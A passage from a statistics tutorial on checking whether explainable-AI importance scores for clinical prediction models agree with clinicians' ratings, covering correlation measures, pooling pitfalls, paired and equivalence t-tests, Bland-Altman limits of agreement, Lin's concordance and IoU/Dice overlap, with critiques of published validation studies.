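| Heart disease | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Pulse rate | −5 | −1 | 5 |

The products add up to 21. The squared distances add up to 94 for the scores and 6 for the ratings, so *r* = 21 / √(94 × 6) = 0.88.

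Doubling all of model A's scores, or adding 10 to each, would leave *r* at 0.88. *r* can therefore be high even when the model and the clinician disagree widely. If a radiologist gives the X-ray 60%, 70% and 80% of the weight for three patients, and a model gives it 10%, 12% and 14%, *r* is exactly 1, although only the radiologist treats the X-ray as the main evidence. Detecting this difference requires a measure of absolute agreement.

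Pearson's *r* also assumes a linear relation. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are in the same order as ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but *r* is only 0.93 because the points lie on a curve.

The steps between ratings also need to be equal, so that going from 1 to 2 means as much as going from 4 to 5. Guarrasi and colleagues labelled point 2 of their scale "a bit significant" and point 3 "neutral", and a radiologist who went by the words might have ranked them in the opposite order.

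### When one score dominates

Model B's *r* is 84 / √(1480 × 6) = 0.89, slightly higher than model A's. But when oxygen saturation is removed, model B's *r* falls to exactly 0, while model A's falls only to 0.85.

Saccenti explains in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* why a single point can do this. An outlier acts like a second group with one member, and the line from the main group to the outlier determines *r*, regardless of the correlation within the main group. SHAP scores are prone to this because one or two variables in a model often score much higher than the rest.

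Rank correlations are less sensitive to an extreme score. Spearman's *ρ* (rho) is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so a score of 45 counts the same as a score of 6 if both are the highest. *MyoMiner*, a paper on gene activity in muscle, gives a common shortcut, in which *d* is the difference between a variable's two ranks:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties, and six variables rated in whole numbers from 1 to 5 must include at least one tie. For model B, the shortcut gives 0.50. The correct value is 0.46, found by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks, with tied variables sharing their average rank.

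Kendall's *τ* (tau) compares the variables two at a time. Six variables form 15 pairs. Model B puts 8 pairs in the same order as the doctor and 3 in the opposite order, and the doctor rated the variables equally in the other 4. Tau-b, the version that corrects for ties, is (8 − 3) / √(15 × 11) = 0.39.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B without oxygen saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0 |
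| Spearman's *ρ* | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Kendall's *τ* | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0 |

Both rank measures clearly separate the two models. Kendall's *τ* is usually lower than Spearman's *ρ* on the same data, so a *τ* from one validation is not directly comparable with a *ρ* from another. Saccenti also warns that one or two outliers barely affect Spearman's *ρ*, but more of them raise it.

Model B's output depends far more on oxygen saturation than on all its other inputs combined, but the inputs would rank the same if oxygen saturation scored 6. Developers should report a rank correlation alongside *r* and show the scatter plot, where a dominant point is obvious.

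### Which pairs to correlate

With ratings of several variables for many patients, developers can form the pairs in different ways.

| Pairs | What the correlation shows |
|---|---|
| All variables for one patient | Whether model and clinician order this patient's findings alike |
| All patients for one variable | Whether the variable matters more to the model in the same patients as it does to the clinician |
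| Everything together | A mixture of the two |

Agreement within a patient can be high even if the clinician ignores what is particular to that patient. If a doctor gave every child the ratings in the table above, those ratings would still correlate well with the scores of any model that usually ranks oxygen saturation highest and pulse rate lowest. But the correlation across children for oxygen saturation would be undefined, because the doctor's rating would be the same for every child.

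A simple check is to correlate the model's scores for each patient with the clinician's ratings for a different patient. If the correlation is nearly as high as for the correct pairs, the agreement mostly reflects pneumonia in general rather than the individual patient. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' correction for the average gaze pattern served the same purpose.

### How pooling creates a correlation

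Pooling the scores for all patients and data types can produce a high correlation even when the model's and clinician's scores vary independently from patient to patient. Suppose importance is split between clinical data and X-ray, with the two shares summing to 1. Both the clinician and the model give the clinical data 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across patients. Their variations are unrelated, so the correlation across patients is 0 for either data type.

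Now pool the two data types, so that each patient contributes two pairs. The average of all the shares is 0.5, because each patient's two shares sum to 1. Clinical data lie 0.2 above this average and the X-ray 0.2 below it, give or take the variation between patients. The pooled variance, which is the same for clinician and model, is

0.2² + 0.05² = 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425

The covariance is the average product of the clinician's and the model's distances from 0.5. The patient-to-patient variations are unrelated and add nothing to it, which leaves 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The pooled correlation is therefore

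*r* = 0.04 / 0.0425 = 0.94

If the true correlation across patients is *q*, the pooled result is (0.04 + 0.0025*q*) / 0.0425. Even if the model's share always fell when the clinician's rose (*q* = −1), the pooled *r* would be 0.88, because almost all of it comes from both giving clinical data more weight than the X-ray.

Pooling data from separate groups can produce a correlation that is absent within each group. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Correlation, regression, and repeated data*, describe an extreme case in which repeated measurements of two people form two separate clusters and give a high correlation "despite there being no relation whatsoever". Saccenti simulated two groups of 100 observations with within-group correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08. One group was centred on 40 for both variables and the other on 43, with a standard deviation of 1, and merging them gave *r* = 0.76. Pooling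 can also hide a relation. In another of Saccenti's simulations, two groups each had a correlation of 0.72, but the merged data had a correlation of only 0.20.

Guarrasi and colleagues do not state precisely how they pooled their vectors. They describe correlating the importance of the data types "over the instances", and report a single number for each pair, between 0.77 and 0.84 for the model and a radiologist. One number may be enough, because if both sets of shares sum to 1, each patient's X-ray share is 1 minus the clinical data's share, and the correlation across patients is the same for both data types. The softmax makes the radiologists' shares sum to 1, but they describe no such step for the model's scores.

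If they did pool the data types, the correlations could be high without any agreement about individual patients. With the averages in the example and a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.05, unrelated shares give a pooled *r* of 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. Pooling would also inflate the correlations between radiologists, so comparing the model with them would not reveal the problem. A separate correlation across patients for each data type would show whether the model and the radiologists agree about individual patients.

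### One nephrologist and a kidney-transplant model

A global comparison has one pair per variable, however many patients the data include. Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, for a model that predicts loss of the kidney, its rejection by the immune system, and death after a kidney transplant. They used records of 3,382 transplants at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with laboratory results over time, fixed facts such as age and blood group, and doctors' notes. The model's AUC for kidney loss within 90 days was 0.96.

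A nephrologist (kidney specialist) rated the relevance of each input variable to each outcome, from 1 (very relevant) to 5 (not relevant). Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with the mean absolute SHAP scores and found Spearman correlations of 0.62 for kidney loss, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death. Because low ratings meant high relevance, agreement would give a negative correlation with the raw ratings, so they presumably reversed the ratings first.

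For kidney loss, the top two variables were creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Protein in the urine and drugs that suppress the immune system also scored high, and the nephrologist considered them relevant. The clearest disagreement was over the white blood cell count. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agreement was weakest for death because their data mostly describe the kidneys, while people die of many causes.

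Such comparisons are unusual in this field. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, found no study using SHAP, LIME or a similar method that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians.

But the comparison covers only part of what the model uses. Adding the doctors' notes raised the AUC by about 0.06 for kidney loss and rejection, and Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell which parts of the notes contribute to a prediction. They also list as a limitation that the ratings come from one person. They still conclude in the abstract that SHAP "confirmed alignment with clinical reasoning", which is a strong claim to base on correlations from 0.42 to 0.62.

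### How uncertain a correlation is

Kumar and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Their model has 26 variables, and the nephrologist reportedly assessed each one, so *n* is 26 if all of them entered the correlation. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* sets out the usual way to calculate an approximate 95% interval. First transform the correlation:

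*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The 95% confidence interval for *z* is *z* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and both ends convert back to correlations with *r* = (e^(2*z*) − 1) / (e^(2*z*) + 1). For a correlation of 0.62 over ten variables, *z* is 0.725 and the margin is 1.96 / √7 = 0.741. The ends are −0.016 and 1.466, which convert to −0.02 and 0.90. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no correlation to a very strong one.

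| Outcome | Correlation | Interval with 10 variables | Interval with 26 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney loss | 0.62 | −0.02 to 0.90 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| Rejection | 0.54 | −0.14 to 0.87 | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| Death | 0.42 | −0.28 to 0.83 | 0.04 to 0.69 |

With 26 variables, all three intervals exclude zero, but they are so wide that the lower correlation for death may be due to chance. Rank correlations need slightly wider intervals. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* recommends multiplying the margin by √(1 + *r*²/2) for its own outlier-resistant measures, and the same correction is common for Spearman's *ρ*. With this correction, the interval for kidney loss is 0.27 to 0.82.

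Few clinical models have enough variables for a precise estimate of the correlation. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared a SHAP ranking of 18 clinical variables with a language model's rankings under four kinds of prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, and only the highest was statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent pairs and a model's variables overlap in what they measure. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so the two carry nearly the same information. In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, eGFR had the highest SHAP score in three types of model. When the researchers removed it and retrained the models, creatinine had the highest score each time. If a nephrologist rates both as very relevant and a model scores both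 highly, the correlation counts what is nearly a single agreement about kidney function as two.

Closely related variables also make the model's ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models trained on the same breast-cancer data. Two nearly interchangeable measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining could therefore change a model's correlation with a clinician's ratings even if its predictions stayed equally accurate. Developers can retrain the model several times and report the range of correlations.

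Importance rankings also differ between types of model. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of thyroid lumps, found a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between the SHAP rankings from logistic regression and XGBoost, and 0.69 between those from logistic regression and a random forest. By this rough comparison, the correlation of 0.62 between a model and a nephrologist is not especially low.

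The choice of variables can also raise the correlation. Bland and Altman point out, in a discussion of measurement error, that samples of very different people give larger correlations than samples of similar people, and the same applies to variables. For the five variables that remained for model B without oxygen saturation, every correlation was 0. Adding three variables that nobody thinks matter, such as the day of the week, each with a rating of 1 and a score of 0, raises Pearson's *r* to 0.71 and Spearman's *ρ* to 0.77, although the model's scores match the doctor's ratings no better for the original five. The kidney model's variables include gender and blood group, which the nephrologist considered unimportant and which had little importance in the model. Developers should check whether the correlation survives among the variables that clinicians consider at least somewhat relevant.

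### Repeated ratings from the same clinician

When clinicians rate individual patients, a validation has many more ratings than independent pairs. In Guarrasi and colleagues' study, four radiologists each rated two data types for 96 patients, which makes 768 ratings. When the importance shares of the two data types sum to 1, the second share adds no information. A second radiologist's opinion of the same patient adds less information than an opinion of a new patient. With 768 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.82. With one pair per patient, the interval is 0.71 to 0.86.

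Bland and Altman (1994) show how pooling repeated observations can create a false finding. They used random numbers to generate five observations of two unrelated variables for each of five imaginary people. The correlation between the people's averages was −0.67, which is not significant with five points (p = 0.22). Pooling all 25 observations gave a weaker correlation of −0.47, but it appeared significant (p = 0.02) because the test treated 25 observations as 25 people. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations do not solve this problem, because they also assume independent pairs (Bakdash and Marusich, *Repeated Measures Correlation*, 2017).

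Pooling can also create a correlation because of clinicians' rating habits, for example if a generous rater happens to see the patients with high model scores.

One remedy is to remove each clinician's average before correlating. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, do this with a regression that fits parallel lines, one for each person. The correlation is the square root of the share of the variation within people that the slope explains, with the same sign as the slope. In their example, 47 measurements of acidity and carbon dioxide from eight patients had a pooled correlation of −0.07. The correlation within patients was −0.51, so pooling had hidden a relation.

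In a validation, each line can represent a clinician, a variable or a data type, depending on which differences the developers want to remove. With one line for each data type, the pooled correlation of 0.94 in the earlier example drops to 0. Bakdash and Marusich, who released software for the method, recommend plotting the lines, because a result near zero can mean either that there is no relation for anyone or that strong relations in opposite directions cancel out.

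To check whether the model ranks each patient's findings as the clinician does, developers can calculate one correlation per patient and average them. They usually average the *z* values from the interval formula and convert the result back. Correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 then give 0.71, compared with a plain mean of 0.60. Developers should estimate the uncertainty from how much the correlations differ between patients. They should also show the distribution of the correlations, since the average could be 0.5 even if model and clinician disagree completely for one group of patients.

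Averaging the patients' correlations does not work when there are only two data types. Two points always lie on a straight line, so each patient's correlation is 1 or −1, or undefined if the clinician rates both data types equally. Averaging also does not remove agreement that comes from an order of importance that is the same for every patient, so the comparison with mismatched patients is still needed.

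A mixed model can handle all these sources of variation together:

rating = *a* + *b* × score + clinician + patient + variable + error

The clinician term accounts for some clinicians giving higher ratings than others, and the variable term accounts for some variables mattering in every patient. The slope *b* then shows how much a rating rises with the model's score after adjusting for these differences. Developers can also let *b* vary between clinicians to see whether the model's scores track some clinicians' ratings more closely than others'. Bakdash and Marusich caution that mixed models need more data and are harder to specify and interpret. Four clinicians are too few to estimate reliably how much clinicians in general differ, so it is safer to estimate a separate constant for each of them and limit the conclusion to those four.

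## Testing for a difference in means, and why a non-significant result is not agreement

Correlation cannot detect a constant shift between a model's scores and a clinician's ratings, but a paired t-test can. Developers subtract the clinician's value from the model's for each patient. If the *n* differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, then

*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*)

The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero in the population the patients represent. The p-value is the probability of a *t* at least as far from zero as the observed one if that hypothesis is true, so a small p-value is evidence that the average difference is not zero.

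Guarrasi and colleagues relied instead on a non-significant result. They counted a high correlation as coherence if the t-test gave p > 0.05, and all their comparisons passed. Bland and Altman (2012), in *Agreed Statistics*, called testing the difference between means a "deeply flawed" way to analyse agreement.

### Passing the test without agreeing

Suppose a clinician and two models each score the importance of the X-ray for four patients:

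| Patient | Clinician | Reversed model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Mean difference from clinician | | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with clinician | | −1 | 1 |

Both models have a *t* of 0 and a p-value of 1. The rule would reject the reversed model because of its correlation, but the flat model would meet both criteria even though it barely distinguishes between the patients.

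Real measurements can also disagree widely without a significant difference in their means. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small flow meter. The correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.94. The mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute, with a 95% confidence interval of −22.0 to 17.8, so a t-test would not find a significant difference. But for some people the two readings were up to 80 litres per minute apart, which is too much for clinical use.

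The verdict also depends on the number of patients. Here the model scores the X-ray 0.10 higher than the clinician does on average:

| Patients | Standard deviation of differences | *t* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 0.049 |
| 96 | 0.20 | 4.90 | below 0.00001 |
| 96 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 0.11 |

The difference between the model and the clinician becomes significant only when the study has at least 18 patients, so a smaller study would count them as agreeing. The last row shows that erratic scores also help the model pass. With 96 patients, a model that fails when its differences from the clinician are fairly consistent would pass if they varied three times as much.

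The rule's two requirements, a high correlation and a non-significant t-test, work against each other. A higher correlation makes the differences between paired scores less variable, so a difference in means is easier to detect. If the model's and the clinician's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.20 across 96 patients, and their means differ by 0.05, a paired t-test gives p = 0.09 when the scores are uncorrelated. When they correlate at 0.80, it gives p = 0.0002, so the model fails the requirement because its scores are more closely correlated with the clinician's.

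The test can be completely uninformative when it compares importance shares. If a model and a clinician both divide a total of 1 among the same variables, their average share is the same however they divide it. For example, if the model gives the X-ray 0.9 and the clinical data 0.1, and a radiologist does the reverse, the differences are 0.8 and −0.8, which average to 0. Adding more patients doesn't help, because each patient's differences cancel out.

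The softmax makes each radiologist's two shares sum to 1, so pooling the data types would have given every pair of radiologists equal means and p = 1. Guarrasi and colleagues report p-values from 0.28 to 0.50, which suggests that they tested one data type at a time. If they computed the correlations from the same vectors, pooling did not inflate them.

Guarrasi and colleagues' p-values give some information about the average shift. For 96 patients and a two-sided test, p = 0.26 corresponds to a *t* of about 1.13, and the 95% interval for the mean difference extends to about a third of the standard deviation of the differences. They do not report that standard deviation, but the limit would be a shift of 0.05 if it were 0.15, or 0.13 if it were 0.40.

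### The test needs a common scale

Changing the units of one set of scores does not change a correlation, but it can make a non-significant t-test result significant. In the earlier example of six findings in a child with pneumonia, model A's SHAP scores ran from 1 to 12 percentage points and the doctor's ratings from 2 to 5. The mean difference (score minus rating) is 3, with p = 0.08. If the same scores are written as proportions, from 0.01 to 0.12, the mean difference is −2.94, with p = 0.001. The correlation is 0.88 in both cases. Neither p-value is meaningful, because the test subtracts points on a rating scale from amounts of risk, which are in different units.

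Two sets of scores between 0 and 1 can also be on different scales. Guarrasi and colleagues average each data type's shift over its latent code, which has 4,608 numbers for the X-ray and 8 for the clinical data. If eight numbers in each code shifted by 1 and the rest did not change, the clinical data would score 1 and the X-ray about 0.002, although the total shift was the same. A radiologist's rating does not depend on the length of the code.

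Rescaling the ratings can also create or remove a shift. If a radiologist rates the X-ray 5 and the clinical data 4, a model's share of 0.65 for the X-ray is below the radiologist's share when the ratings are converted with a softmax (0.73), but above it when each rating is divided by their sum (0.56).

*Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) suggests regression for measurements in different units. Developers can use it to predict the clinician's rating from the model's score, with a 95% prediction interval for a single new rating. For model A, a score of 10 points predicts a rating of 3.9, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.7. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 are all compatible with that score, even though the correlation is 0.88.

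Testing whether the regression line has a slope of 1 is not a reliable test of agreement. Random error in the measurement on the horizontal axis flattens the line, even when neither measurement is systematically too high or too low. Bland and Altman simulated two unbiased measurements of the same quantity and got a slope of 0.84, significantly below 1.

### Two t-tests with opposite readings

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to a correlation, and this often comes from a different t-test. Its null hypothesis is that the correlation is zero:

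*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

For *r* = 0.77 and 96 patients, *t* is 0.77 × √94 / √(1 − 0.77²) = 11.7, and the p-value is very small. A small p-value here is evidence of a linear relation, whereas in the paired test it is evidence of a difference in means.

Guarrasi and colleagues list their paired p-values as "corresponding" to the correlations, so a reader could mistake p = 0.37 beside *r* = 0.77 for a test of the correlation and conclude that the correlation could easily be due to chance. A correlation that strong could easily arise by chance only with three or four patients.

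A significant correlation is not evidence of agreement either. Bland and Altman call the significance test irrelevant to the question of agreement, since it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. A model and a doctor may have less in common than two such methods, so a significant correlation between them is worth reporting, but it shows only that some linear relation exists.

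### When two explanation methods "do not differ"

Researchers make the same mistake when they compare explanation methods and treat p > 0.05 as proof that the methods perform equally well. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. The trial's researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

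Many studies of a real effect can each give a non-significant result. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

Guarrasi and colleagues' comparison of latent shift with established methods also relies on a non-significant result (p > 0.05). For image regions, latent shift's mean IoU with the radiologists was 0.45 points lower than that of integrated gradients. The paper gives a standard deviation for each method but no confidence interval for the difference.

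Suppose the paired differences between these two methods have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the test used 96 patients, it would give p > 0.05 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.1 points, which is good evidence that the methods overlap about equally with the radiologists' outlines. If it used one average per radiologist (*n* = 4), it would also give p > 0.05, but the interval would run from −4.3 to 5.2 points, so a sizeable difference would still be possible.

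### Testing for equivalence

Drug researchers face a similar problem when showing that the body absorbs two formulations of a drug equally well. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the usual practice of the time, which was to test for a difference at the 0.05 level and also require an estimated power of 0.80, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter.

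The power requirement stops tiny studies from passing, but a precise study can still fail because of a trivial difference. In a study of 96 patients, a mean difference of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives p = 0.016, though few people would care about a shift of one percentage point.

The two one-sided tests reverse the burden of proof. Developers first choose a margin, *δ*, the smallest average difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, and they must reject both possibilities:

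*t*₁ = (*d̄* + *δ*) / (*s* / √*n*)

*t*₂ = (*δ* − *d̄*) / (*s* / √*n*)

Both values must exceed the one-sided 5% critical value. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between −*δ* and *δ*.

For a worked example, suppose a radiologist gives the X-ray an average share of 0.50 and a model gives it 0.52, so *d̄* = 0.02. Both sets of shares have a standard deviation of 0.20, and they correlate at 0.80. The variance of the differences is

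*s*² = 0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.016

so *s* = 0.126. With 96 patients, *s* / √*n* is 0.0129. For a margin of 0.05, *t*₁ = 0.07 / 0.0129 = 5.4 and *t*₂ = 0.03 / 0.0129 = 2.3. The critical value is 1.66, so the averages are equivalent within the margin.

| | 10 patients | 96 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test for a difference | p = 0.63 | p = 0.12 |
| 90% interval for the mean difference | −0.053 to 0.093 | −0.001 to 0.041 |
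| Equivalent within 0.05? | Not shown | Yes |

The difference in means is further from statistical significance in the smaller study, but that study cannot show equivalence. Noisy scores also make equivalence harder to show, so developers no longer benefit from noisy data when they have to show equivalence.

But saying that two averages are equivalent is a weak claim. If the reversed model from the first table kept its pattern over 96 patients, the 90% interval for its mean difference would be −0.08 to 0.08. The model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, even though it ranks the patients in exactly the wrong order.

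### Limits of agreement

To find out how far a model and a clinician differ on individual patients, developers can use the method that Bland and Altman proposed in 1986. The 95% limits of agreement are

*d̄* − 1.96*s* and *d̄* + 1.96*s*

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits. In the worked example, the limits are 0.02 ± 0.25, or −0.23 and 0.27. If the radiologist gives a patient's X-ray a share of 0.50, the model could easily give it 0.30 or 0.75. So this model passes the correlation rule and the equivalence test, yet it often ranks the data types differently from the radiologist.

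The limits are estimates, each with a standard error of about √(3*s*²/*n*). With 96 patients, the 95% interval for the upper limit runs from 0.22 to 0.31. The flow meter comparison had limits of about −80 and 76 litres per minute, but it included only 17 people, so the interval for the upper limit was wide, from 41 to 110.

In a second data set from the 1986 paper, the t-test fails in the other direction. Two ways of measuring oxygen saturation differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. The interval excludes zero, so a t-test would report a significant difference, and the p > 0.05 rule would reject the oxygen monitors even though it would have accepted the flow meters. But the limits of agreement were only −2.0 and 2.8 points, and Bland and Altman were confident that the new method could replace the old one.

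The method assumes that the differences have the same mean and spread at all levels of importance. Shares do not meet this assumption near 0 and 1. If the model's and the clinician's shares average 0.95, for example, they can differ by at most 0.10. Constant limits are therefore too wide at the extremes and too narrow in the middle. Reporting the percentage of patients whose difference stays within the margin is simpler.

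A plot of the differences reveals such problems, but the horizontal axis should show the average of model and clinician. Plotting against the clinician's rating alone produces a misleading slope. When a clinician happens to rate a finding too high, the model's score minus the rating is likely to be low, so the model's scores seem too low for findings that clinicians rate highly. *Applying the Right Statistics* simulated data with no real relation, and the differences correlated at −0.31 with one of the measurements (p = 0.002) but at only −0.06 with the average of the two.

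### Lin's concordance correlation

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a single number for how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line where both are equal. With standard deviations *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, it is

*ρ*c = 2*r* *s*ₓ*s*ᵧ / [*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²]

Unlike Pearson's *r*, *ρ*c falls if the means or the spreads differ. The flat model has *r* = 1 but a spread one-fifth of the clinician's, which lowers *ρ*c to 0.38. The reversed model scores −1. In the worked example, *ρ*c is 0.064 / 0.0804 = 0.80, almost the same as *r* because the means and spreads nearly match.

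The statistics program MedCalc quotes a scale on which a concordance correlation coefficient (*ρ*c) below 0.90 is "poor". That is too strict for opinions about importance, because it would rate agreement as poor for five of the six pairs of radiologists in Guarrasi and colleagues' study. Those five pairs had a Pearson's *r* below 0.90, and *ρ*c can never exceed the absolute value of *r* (NCSS, *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient*).

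The coefficient also depends on how much the scores vary between patients. If the shares in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.20, with the same differences between model and radiologist, *ρ*c would drop from 0.80 to 0.44. The limits of agreement would stay the same, and they are in the units of the scores, so developers can compare them with a margin.

### Choosing a margin for importance scores

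Bland and Altman insist that researchers should decide how large a difference is acceptable before the analysis, and on clinical rather than statistical grounds. For flow meters, they could judge this by the effect on treatment, since a difference of 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's care but one of 100 might. Importance scores rarely affect care so directly, and no customary margin exists for them.

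Developers can set a margin by looking at how the software will use the scores. If the software tells the radiologist which data type mattered more, an error changes that message only when it moves a share across 0.5. A difference of 0.10 is harmless for a patient with a share of 0.80 but could change the message for one with a share of 0.55. Developers could then measure how often the model and the clinician name different data types, and compare the result with a maximum acceptable percentage set in advance.

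The rating scale also limits how small a margin can sensibly be. If a radiologist gives two ratings of 4, raising one to 5 moves its share after a softmax from 0.50 to 0.73. Requiring agreement within 0.05 for each patient would therefore demand more precision than the scale allows. An average over many patients can be more precise, so a margin of 0.05 can still make sense for the mean difference.

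Probably the best basis for judging the limits of agreement is how well clinicians agree with themselves. They rate the same patients again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. If the differences between a radiologist's two sessions average about zero and have a standard deviation of 0.12, 95% of them should be within 1.96 × 0.12 = 0.24 of zero. Bland and Altman call this number the repeatability coefficient and compare it with the limits of agreement. Limits of −0.23 and 0.27 would mean that the model differs from the radiologist only slightly more than the radiologist's own ratings differ between sessions.

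This margin gets easier to meet as the clinicians get less consistent. If their repeatability coefficient were 0.60, almost any model would pass. Developers should therefore set a maximum for the margin. If the clinicians' inconsistency exceeds it, developers should conclude that the ratings are too unreliable to validate a model.

### What the paired t-test can detect

With scores on a common scale, the paired t-test is a good way to find a systematic shift, such as a model that gives images more weight than clinicians do. Suppose the model gives the X-ray an average share of 0.60, a radiologist gives it 0.45, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. With 96 patients, *t* is 7.3, and the 95% interval for the shift is 0.11 to 0.19. The correlation could still be high. Bland and Altman give a similar case, in which ultrasound and magnetic resonance measurements of the volume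 of 40 kidneys differed by about 25% on average, which a correlation would not have shown at all.

Developers should report the size of the difference in means and its confidence interval as well as the p-value. They should also run the test separately for each clinician, because opposite tendencies in two clinicians can cancel out when their ratings are pooled.

A significant shift still needs an explanation. The model may depend too heavily on the image, or the radiologists may underrate how much they use it. The shift may also come from the method used to put ratings and scores on one scale, which developers can check by repeating the test with another reasonable method.

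## Measuring overlap between top features and highlighted regions

When clinicians tick variables or outline part of an image, there are no ratings to correlate or average. Developers then usually compute the intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. If *A* is the set of variables or pixels that the explanation marks as important and *B* is the clinician's set, their overlap divided by their union is

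*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Some studies report the Dice coefficient, which divides the shared count by the average size of the two sets:

*D* = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|) = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

Dice is higher than IoU for any partial overlap. An IoU of 0.50 is a Dice of 0.67, so readers need to convert one to the other before comparing a study that reports IoU with one that reports Dice. For a single patient, both measures rank two explanations in the same order, but their averages across patients can rank two methods differently. A method with IoUs of 0.50 and 0.50 for two patients has a mean IoU of 0.50 and a mean Dice of 0.67. A method with IoUs of 1.00 and 0.05 has a higher mean IoU (0.53) but a lower mean Dice (0.55).

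### How much overlap to expect by chance

Guarrasi and colleagues' COVID-19 model used 34 clinical variables. Suppose a model's top 5 of these and a clinician's top 5 have 3 in common. The two lists contain 7 different variables, so the IoU is 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and the Dice coefficient is 6/10 = 0.60.

Random picks would also overlap a little. If each side picks *k* of *p* variables at random, each of the clinician's variables has a probability of *k*/*p* of being among the model's, so they share *k*²/*p* on average. The union is 2*k* minus the shared variables, which gives a chance level of about

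(*k*²/*p*) / (2*k* − *k*²/*p*) = *k* / (2*p* − *k*)

| Variables each side picks, of 34 | Shared by chance | Chance IoU | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 24 | 16.9 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 26.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The formula is slightly too low for small sets (the exact average for 5 of 34 variables is 0.087). Two random sets of 5 share three or more variables only 1.5% of the time, so an IoU of 0.43 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But two sets of 24 must share at least 14 variables, and random picks would give an IoU of 0.55 on average.

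The model's mean IoU with the four radiologists was 0.53 for variables. That is far above chance if the model and the radiologists typically marked about 5 variables each, but no better than chance if they marked about 24, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many they marked. Pairs of radiologists overlapped to a similar degree, but this doesn't show that the model's overlap was better than chance, because the same chance level would apply to them.

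*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) derives the IoU expected by chance for sets of different sizes, to test whether two species share more habitats than chance would produce. If one side marks a proportion *a* of the items and the other independently marks a proportion *b*, the expected IoU is *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*). The paper subtracts this from the observed IoU, so zero means chance-level overlap.

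The consistency index, also called Kuncheva's index, puts the result on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* describes it and IoU as apparently the most widely accepted measures (2024) for comparing top-*k* lists. When both sides pick *k* of *d* variables and share *r*, it is

(*rd* − *k*²) / [*k*(*d* − *k*)]

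*Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports it beside IoU to show how much a model's chosen variables change when the patients change. It can reverse the order of two results:

| Picks and shared variables | IoU | Consistency index |
|---|---|---|
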